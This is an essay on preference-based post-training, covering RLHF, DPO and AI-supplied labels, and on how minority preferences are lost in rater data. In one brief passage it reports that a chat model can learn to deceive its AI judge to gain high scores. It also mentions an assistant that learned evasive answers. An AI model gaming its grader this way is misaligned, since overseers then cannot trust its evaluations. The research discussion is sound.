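# How Minority Preferences Are Lost When Language Models Stand In for Human Raters

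## How preference labels train a model, and how language models came to supply them

Developers build a chat model in two broad steps. They first train it on a very large body of text, then adjust its behaviour so that it answers people in useful and acceptable ways. The second step is called post-training, and much of it relies on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label for the better one. At first people supplied the labels, but language models now supply many of them. A language model used this way is called a simulated annotator. This arrangement raises a problem wherever people disagree, because a label that records only one winner leaves out minority preferences. A minority preference is a considered preference that fewer than half of the relevant people hold on a given pair.

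xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company's announcement of a new version of its chat model, contains a pair of responses on which reasonable people could differ. A user writes "I miss my cat so much it hurts." The older model replies in five sentences: it offers sympathy, compares the loss of a pet to losing a piece of one's heart, and asks for a favourite memory. The newer model's reply is about twice as long. It calls the ache brutal, dwells on the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep, assures the user that the cat had a good life and knew it, and ends with a heart. xAI presents the longer reply as the improvement, and many readers would agree. Others might find it presumptuous, since the model knows nothing about this cat (the message does not even establish that the cat is dead), or might just want fewer words from a machine at such a moment. Neither preference is a mistake. Suppose, purely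 for illustration, that seven people in ten prefer the longer reply.

### From a label to a trained model

Developers usually train a chat model on preference labels with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three phases. First, the developer fine-tunes the chat model on good example answers. Second, the developer samples two responses to each prompt, asks a rater which is better, and uses the rater's choices to train a reward model, which scores responses. Third, the chat model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce higher-scoring responses.

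The reward model receives a list of triples, each made up of a prompt, the winning response and the losing response. If one randomly chosen person rates the cat replies, there is a 30% chance that the triple names the shorter one as the winner. If the developer asks many people and keeps only the majority's choice, the longer reply wins almost every time. Either way, the triple doesn't record who chose or how many others would have chosen differently. A label that names only the winner is called a hard label, while a soft label gives a probability, such as 0.7 for the longer reply.

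To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the scores $r$ of two responses $A$ and $B$ to a prompt $x$ into the probability that a person prefers $A$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, and this difference is the reward margin. A margin of zero corresponds to an even split, and a large margin to near-unanimity. Training then looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, by minimising

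$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser, and the expectation runs over the dataset. In words: for every pair, the reward model pays a penalty that grows as it assigns a lower probability to the response that the rater chose.

The formula can partly represent a divided population. Given enough labels from randomly chosen individuals, a reward model could learn a moderate margin that corresponds to a 70% probability of preferring the longer reply. But the model has one score function for everybody, so it can't distinguish seven people who firmly want the longer reply and three who firmly want the shorter one from ten people who all waver and each pick the longer reply seven times in ten. And if the labels name the longer reply every time, training on them can't recover the preference of the other three people.

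Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this phase, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The objective deliberately rewards high scores rather than giving each kind of response as often as people prefer it. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a developer wants the model to be aware of but not to assert in half of its answers. The argument is convincing for matters of fact, but it applies poorly to the cat replies, where the three people in ten who are in the minority are not wrong about any fact.

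The paper's own contribution is a shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The objective above has a known solution, in which the chat model's probabilities are those of the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Turned round, this equation expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and the loss becomes

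$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The developer can minimise this loss directly over the chat model, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still uses the triples and the single score function, so a preference missing from the labels is also missing from the trained model.

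### Constitutional AI

Preference training does not require human raters. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harmfulness. They reasoned that AI supervision might be more efficient than collecting human feedback, that people can inspect a short list of principles but cannot summarise tens of thousands of individual labels, and that changing the objective would no longer require collecting new data. They were also unhappy that an earlier assistant had learned from human labels to evade harmful prompts. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, probably because the instructions asked simply for the more harmless response. So from the start, AI labels served partly to override a preference that human raters had expressed, as well as to reduce the work of collecting human feedback.

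First, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful content, criticised its own answers against a written principle, and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions, and that model then produced pairs of responses. A separate feedback model received the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. One of these principles was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probability that the feedback model assigned to each letter as a soft label. They collected 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a reward model on both. The remaining steps were ordinary RLHF. When the labels come from an AI, the method is called reinforcement learning from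 AI feedback (RLAIF).

Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. But when the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it usually chose one option clearly, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues forced them into the range from 40% to 60%, because otherwise the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

The researchers checked these soft labels against comparisons that they and their colleagues had written and ranked, so a well-calibrated 0.7 means that the feedback model picks the researchers' answer about seven times in ten. The label is therefore not a preference distribution, that is, the share of a population on each side. The clamp at 40–60% doesn't reflect shares of people either, since the researchers chose it for its effect on the assistant. They acknowledged that they had picked the sixteen principles, and so the values these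 expressed, in a fairly ad hoc way, and they thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

Crowdworkers compared the finished models and judged the AI-supervised assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained with human feedback. They had new instructions to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones.

### The comparison with human labels

Constitutional AI combined AI labels with human labels and self-revision, so it did not show how the two kinds of label compare on the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran that comparison at Google on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The annotator was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model, and the model being trained was the smallest in the same family. For each pair of responses, they asked the annotator to output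 "1" or "2", computed the probability of each, and used those probabilities as a soft label. The order of the responses affected the answer, so they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the two results. The large model favoured the same position both times in 18% of the summary pairs, and the smallest model did so in 56%. In these cases, averaging moves the label towards an even split, which looks like divided public opinion although it comes only from the order in which the responses were shown.

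They trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the original human labels, ran reinforcement learning with each, and had people judge the outcome. The baseline is the model before any preference training.

| Task | Result with AI labels | Result with human labels | AI labels against human labels | Reward model's accuracy on unseen human labels (AI-trained / human-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
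| Summarisation | beats baseline 71% of the time | beats baseline 73% | 50% | 74.2% / 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | beats baseline 63% | beats baseline 64% | 52% | 67.8% / 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% of responses harmless | 76% harmless | not compared | 69.7% / 72.1% |

The two methods did not differ statistically significantly on summaries or helpful dialogue, and the AI labels did better on harmlessness. Both methods lengthened the summaries, and people tend to favour longer ones. Correcting for length lowered the summarisation win rates to 59% and 61%. Lee and colleagues concluded that RLAIF is a viable alternative to RLHF that does not depend on human annotation.

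The result is solid for average preference, but the study could not have shown whether a minority's preferences were lost, because every measure in it either combines people or leaves out the divided cases. The researchers scored the annotator's agreement with people by turning its soft labels into hard ones, so that 0.6 counted as 1, and comparing each with a single human choice. For summaries, they computed this agreement only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, which removes many of the pairs where a second rater might have chosen differently. The win rates pool all raters. If four fifths of them chose the AI-trained summary 55% of the time and the remaining fifth chose it only 30% of the time, the pooled figure would be exactly 50%, and the two methods would look equally good.

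The last column of the table shows that the reward model trained on AI labels predicted unseen human choices less accurately on every task, by eight percentage points in helpful dialogue. Yet the final models scored about the same or better. Lee and colleagues think part of the accuracy gap is natural because the human-trained reward model learned from the same source as the test data. They also infer that such accuracy is an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness. Both points are fair, but the figures also mean that two sets of labels can differ noticeably in what they record about people while the overall win rate hardly changes. The study does not establish whether those differences affected minority preferences more. Lee and colleagues did warn that an off-the-shelf model could pass its biases into the labels and that training could then amplify them.

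### Three ways to use a simulated annotator

The phrase "AI feedback" covers three practices. In one, the model uses its own judgment. Lee and colleagues' simplest prompt, for example, tells the model that it is an expert rater of summaries and asks which of two is better. The prompt doesn't specify for whom, so the answer depends on what the model learned in training.

Constitutional AI judges responses by written principles. A newer, related method uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a rubric for a request that a museum curator might make for five obscure artefacts. Some of its ten items are nearly factual, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts. Others are matters of taste, such as whether the language is engaging enough to stimulate curiosity, and a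 curator who wanted a bare list would not share that taste. People may have little part in writing rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write them for research reports. The model is rewarded for correct format, for quality as judged by another model, and for ranking the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The paper notes that only the last reward rests directly on human comparisons.

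In the remaining practice, imitation, a researcher tells the model to answer as a person of a stated age, country or religion (persona prompting), or asks it to estimate how a population would divide. This is the only practice in which the output is meant to represent particular people, and the only one in which someone can check whether it represents them accurately.

The three can disagree about the cat replies. A model using its own judgment will pick whichever reply its training favours. A principle against asserting what one cannot know favours the short reply, and a principle of acknowledging grief in full probably favours the long one. A model imitating a reserved widower in his seventies may choose differently again. The dataset records every verdict in the same form, either as a triple of prompt, winner and loser or as a probability, so whoever trains on it later sees a "preference"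 in each case. Descriptions of results add to the confusion. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) breaks broad criteria into finer ones, removes redundant items and weights the rest so that overlapping criteria are not counted more than once. It reports that models trained on these scores show "stronger alignment with human preferences". That may well be true on average, but the individual scores do not come from any group of people.

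### How widely developers use AI labels now

Developers say less about their labels than about their models' abilities, but recent documents clearly show that using language models to supply preference labels is established practice at the frontier. For Grok 4.1, xAI used reasoning models as reward models to optimise style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, qualities with no answer key. A model therefore graded the same kind of difference that separates the two cat replies. xAI then tested the new version on live traffic, where users preferred it to the old one in 64.78% of blind comparisons. This test used human judgments but again pooled them, and about a third of the comparisons went the other way.

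Anthropic still pays people for some of this work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. The card describes post-training towards the values in the company's constitution and training data that includes text from other models, but it does not give the proportion of human to AI labels. Models also grade answers after training, and a model in this role is called an LLM judge. Anthropic (2026) tests its latest models for political even-handedness by giving them 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and another Claude model grades the answers.

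*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, describes RLHF and RLAIF as still the predominant way to train models on tasks whose answers nobody can check directly. In the study's experiments, one large language model supplied every preference annotation, about 164,000 training examples, for training smaller models to act as judges. The same large model then evaluated the chat models trained with those judges. The researchers also found that a chat model can learn to get high scores with answers that deceive the judge. Lambert calls RLAIF a default method in post-training, but adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

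Cost is much of the reason language models came to supply preference labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06, including a second query with the responses in reverse order, and that a human label cost $0.67. Lambert's estimates for 2026 are further apart, at less than one cent for an AI label and $1 or more, sometimes over $10, for a human one. AI labels also avoid the delay of recruiting and instructing raters.

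Another reason to use model labels is consistency. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic preference data is low-noise and high-bias. The rule is sensible for a pair with a right answer, since two raters who disagree cannot both be correct and a more consistent annotator is useful. For the cat replies, "noise" is too broad a term, because it covers both raters who misread the message or clicked the wrong button and the three people in ten who read both replies carefully and wanted the shorter one. A simulated annotator that always chose the longer reply would produce more consistent data than those ten people, partly because it would leave out the preference of those three.

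## What human disagreement over responses consists of

Two people may label the same preference pair differently because they want different things from a response. They may also have read the prompt, or the question the developer asked them, in different but equally sensible ways. Or one of them may have misread something, misclicked or stopped paying attention.

Research on language data long did not distinguish between these reasons. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from real differences of opinion, from subjectivity, or from a question with two plausible answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) separates this variation from annotation error, where a rater assigns a label for an invalid reason such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty interface.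 Training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but they can't remove differences in what raters prefer, such as the length of a reply.

### How often raters disagree, and over what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count of disagreement over chat responses, using the individual labels in two datasets from 2024. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said which was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters separately scored each response in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each rater's preference from the gap between the two scores. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, but left out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

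By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Agreement between raters was low in both datasets, at 0.27 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

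| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
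| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters who disagree about this pair probably just prefer different amounts of detail. A HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a kind of database server. In one response, the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it prints a database prompt and waits for a command. Raters with the same tastes may still disagree about this pair, because they have to guess what the user meant.

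Zhang and colleagues conclude that matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual inclinations rather than rater errors. Xu and colleagues restate this as fewer than 25% being pure annotation error, which goes a little too far. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by the raters, and one rater may notice an error that another misses or forgives. Zhang and colleagues also coded the pairs without asking the raters for their reasons. When one response is nearly seven times as long as the other, length is an obvious explanation for a split, but a rater clicking at random could have produced the same split. And because they coded only pairs on which raters diverged, we can't tell how often the same differences in length or format occur in pairs the raters agreed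 on. The analysis does establish that most disagreements have a sensible possible reason.

### Taste and value

Most of the causes in the table are matters of taste. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of explaining a technical concept, where some people want a concise definition and others worked examples, or some want formal notation and others an analogy. People with a minority taste get a worse default answer. They can usually fix it by asking for something shorter or simpler, though they may have to ask every time. Small losses also add up for people who are in the minority on several things. If seven people in ten side with the majority on each of three unrelated matters, only about a third side with the majority on all three.

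Losing a disagreement about values has different consequences from losing one about style. A MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response said there were none, and the other listed some. Another user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, which one model refused to discuss and the other discussed enthusiastically. A medium-length reply can be a tolerable compromise between a long one and a short one, but there is not much room between helping and refusing. The person who wanted the game ideas can't get them by asking for a different style. The person who wanted a refusal in the pet case may have been thinking of the animal, in which case letting each user choose their own setting would not satisfy them either. Gârbacea argues that averaging cannot reconcile preferences about politics, privacy, risk or morality without imposing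 a particular set of values.

The choice of prompts strongly affects how common disagreements over values appear. Safety and the manner of refusing account for a good share of the divergence in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, very likely because MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness. Neither religion nor politics has a separate category in the table. A count based mostly on everyday requests can therefore make value disagreements seem rare, even though a minority has more to lose in them.

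Taste and values are also harder to separate than these examples suggest. Preferring the shorter or longer cat reply for its length is a matter of taste, but some people may also object on principle to the longer one's unfounded assurances.

### The case that dissent is noise

A sceptic can reply that raters who disagree with each other often disagree with themselves too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this. Participants compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, including 74% of those where they had first rated a response much better and 59% of those where they had rated it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, and the test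 counts a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as inconsistent, even though the preference did not reverse. But these participants were judging answers to their own questions, so one would expect them to be more consistent than crowdworkers judging answers to a stranger's.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters for the 39%. Suppose that every rater has a stable preference but picks the other response by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

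$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Now take four such raters who all prefer the same response. The chance that their labels still split is $1 - 0.8^4 - 0.2^4$, or about 59%. The comparison with MultiPref is rough, since the pairs were different and the calculation ignores ties, but it is enough to show that a count of split pairs can't establish by itself that anyone holds a minority preference.

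Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chat responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where one person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the cases to be non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give when they have no opinion. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 on one occasion and a 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like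 a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Constructed preferences also don't fit the sceptic's argument well, because the rater in the Kanye West example may care about both balance and candour. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one response in three out of four contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

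In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences that raters had expressed, and the raters failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that they did not have firm convictions about the responses, but they may still have chosen carefully between two unfamiliar texts and then forgotten which was which.

Raters are consistent at some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. They also gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 checks. Much of raters' inconsistency seems to come from being asked which response is better, and only part of it from carelessness.

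### Telling preference from noise

Discarding unreliable raters is an obvious remedy, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that it changes many of the labels. They used PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each scored the same 150 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix describes a simulation with five raters per request, in which 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters counted and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen out of 150 is 11%, so the 18.6% may combine the two counts or refer to a smaller set of requests.

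The meaning of "inconsistent" here matters more than the exact percentage. PluriHarms has no repeated questions. The researchers instead grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed for each rater $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

The ratio divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A person who scores every request about self-harm near 90 and every request about privacy near 20 gets a low ratio. A person who rates a question about preventing self-harm as harmless and a request for methods as dangerous gets a higher one. Li and colleagues deliberately generated requests that range from benign to clearly harmful, so the second person may just be reading more closely.

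The less consistent half also rated the requests 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable ratings bias the labels towards permissiveness. But the same pattern would appear if permissive people tended to judge case by case. In that case, filtering for data quality would remove a point of view. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

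Asking the same question twice is a more direct test. Over the cat replies, for example, it separates a firm seven-to-three split from ten people who all waver. In the firm split, everyone gives the same answer again. The waverers repeat their first answer only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Ghafouri and colleagues suggest splitting the variance in a set of labels accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{artifact}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{preference}}$$

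The first part comes from people who contradict themselves, and the second from people who are consistent but differ from one another.

Repeating an item does not reveal whether raters interpret it differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may answer consistently even though they disagree about what the word means. Interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to the same item can reveal this ambiguity. Rewording the item is another check, but the results can be hard to interpret. On three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. In one pair, both requests asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person scored them 100 and 0. But raters on average scored the second wording 15 points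 lower, so many of them may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

The number of dissenters on a single item also helps distinguish minority preferences from rater error. With the 20% error rate from above and a preference that everyone shares, four raters would split two to two about 15% of the time. Among 100 raters, about 20 would dissent on average, and 40 dissenters would be almost impossible. Independent errors can't explain that many dissenters, although a shared misreading could. PluriHarms can therefore provide evidence of a minority on a single prompt, which four labels per pair can almost never do.

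Differences between groups of raters are a further reason to think that some of the disagreement in PluriHarms is real. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity rated requests as more harmful, while more educated, male and liberal raters rated them as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues, working with the same dataset, found that such traits barely predict inconsistency. If careless raters are spread fairly evenly across groups, carelessness is a poor explanation for the differences between them. But these differences are small. Raters' traits accounted for about 2% of the variance in scores, or 7% once combinations of traits were included, against 27% for features of the requests. Most of the variation lies between requests, which limits what traits could explain, but the small effect is also a reason not to infer people's answers from their backgrounds.

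### Datasets that keep individual raters

All of these checks need data that records who gave which label. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records this for ratings given during conversations with chat models, which let Ghafouri and colleagues test the consistency of nearly 1,400 of its raters. For DICES, a 2023 dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, Aroyo and colleagues recruited a wide range of people so that researchers could compare ratings across demographic groups. PluriHarms adds questionnaires on values, moral judgment, empathy and familiarity with AI. The data behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are smaller, with 821 usable judgments from 87 people, but each person judged answers to their own queries, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else meant.

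Most preference data is less informative. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public datasets either have one rater per item or merge several raters' labels into one, and leading developers almost stopped describing their raters after 2022. Xu and colleagues want dataset builders to release every rater's labels. HelpSteer2's first release gave only average scores. An average of 3 could mean that five people all found a response middling, or that two loved it, two hated it and one was undecided. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 only because they had the separate labels, which they then released. They found that ordinary reward models score divided pairs much like unanimous ones.

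Researchers who know raters' backgrounds can also reweight a lopsided sample to match a population, as pollsters do. The same information may make individual raters easier to identify, which is a reason to be careful about how much of it to publish.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job adds only $250 to the cost. They recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At that rate, MultiPref's 189 raters, who labelled about 225 examples each, would each get 11 to 18 repeats. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters, who labelled about 75 examples each, would get only four to six. On a fixed budget, a dataset builder who recruits more people to capture a wider range of views will learn less about how firmly each person holds theirs.

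## What is left out before training: responses never offered and labels thrown away

Keeping every rater's labels preserves only the preferences that raters had a chance to express. A developer chooses which responses raters compare, and often throws away some of the labels afterwards. Either decision can remove a minority preference from the training data, whether the labels come from people or from a simulated annotator.

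### When every candidate leans the same way

Some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" to a language model would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about giving healing time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a weakness in the usual way of collecting preferences. If the model that supplies the candidate replies hardly ever writes the religious one, a devout rater has to choose among secular ones. The rater's label may be sincere, but the training data never includes a comparison between a religious reply and a secular one, so the reward model can't learn that anyone prefers the religious one, even if more devout raters are recruited.

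To see how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, compared what people choose with what models write. They collected 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for story ideas or help talking to one's mother. For 70% of these, they prepared responses that differ along one of two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions).

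The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the survey, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, each with four responses: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta chat model. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, the averages centred near "balanced" but spread widely, and people differed far more within countries than between them.

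Then 21 language models answered the same prompts in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response, and the researchers scored the answers on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models fell on the secular-rational side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other. Of the people in the sample, 41% scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

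The main scores leave out every choice of the default Llama answer, which participants picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, so people outside the 41% may often have been content with an ordinary model answer. The researchers excluded the default because it usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, and counting it would have given those values two of the four options.

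The exclusion also leaves few choices to average. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and, at the average rate, chose a non-default response to five or six of them, about three per dimension. With so few choices, someone picking at random among the non-default responses would quite often end up far from the centre. Part of the spread between individuals is therefore probably chance, and fewer people may hold a firm traditional or survival preference than the scores suggest.

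The finding about the models is firmer because it doesn't depend on those averages. The researchers sampled responses in sets of four, usually the most that a rater sees, and checked which values each set covered. They report that 60–80% of sets contained no traditional or no survival-oriented response. Averaged across models, 15% of sets included a traditional response, slightly fewer than that range implies, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its next word, did not reliably improve coverage.

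Sampling more responses is not a practical fix. If a model writes a traditional response with probability $p$, the chance that a set of $k$ independent responses contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If all prompts are alike, 15% coverage with four responses means that $p$ is about 4%. The developer would have to show each rater about 23 responses to reach 60% coverage.

### Asking for responses that differ

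Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this with only a prompt, which tells one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to write all four together, so that each can differ from the ones before it. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, although neither value appears in the prompt.

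In one of the paper's examples, a user says "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four ordinary samples from GPT-4o all say "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one response offers to talk through the task, another suggests starting with five minutes of work, and a third remarks that life isn't all about productivity, so a rater who wants a push can now choose a response that gives one.

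The researchers then tested whether the wider choice helps training. They built three datasets from PRISM prompts. The candidate responses came from one Llama model sampled in the ordinary way in the first dataset, from the 21 models PRISM originally used in the second, and from one Llama model with negatively correlated sampling in the third. GPT-4o picked the response in each set of candidates that best expressed a given value. The researchers tried four methods of moving a chat model towards that value. Prompt steering puts ten example choices in the model's instructions without training it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the winning responses. The other two methods start from the fine-tuned model and add either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. For a Llama model with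 8 billion parameters, the table shows how often GPT-4o found the adapted model's response closer to the target value than the original model's. A result of 50% means no change.

| Target value | Method | Ordinary sampling, one model | Ordinary sampling, 21 models | Negatively correlated sampling, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt steering | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Traditional | Supervised fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
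| Traditional | Fine-tuning and DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | Fine-tuning and GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Survival | Prompt steering | 40.1% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Survival | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9% | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| Survival | Fine-tuning and DPO | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival | Fine-tuning and GRPO | 49.2% | 65.0% | 79.6% |

With ordinary samples from one model, training barely changed the chat model. The researchers say the methods also fail with candidates from 21 models, but that is too strong, since three of the methods reached 61–65% on survival values. Still, one model asked for variety beat 21 models sampled independently in every comparison except prompt steering towards survival values. Asking for variety even helped with values the models already favour. With DPO, the win rate for secular-rational values rose from 53% to 70%, because raters can't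 express a preference for secular replies when every reply is secular.

GPT-4o chose the winners and scored the results. It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 80–91% of the survey responses, depending on language and dimension, and on 86% and 78% of 120 comparisons from the training experiment. The researchers argue that its mistakes matter little because the experiment tests whether training can recover the judge's preferences, right or wrong, from a given set of candidates. The experiment does answer that question, but no person chose any of these responses, so it can't show that a devout user would like what GPT-4o classifies as traditional. One of the Llama responses about procrastination opens with "As someone who values productivity", which a reader who shares that value might still find stilted. The researchers told the model to leave out such openings in their later data collection.

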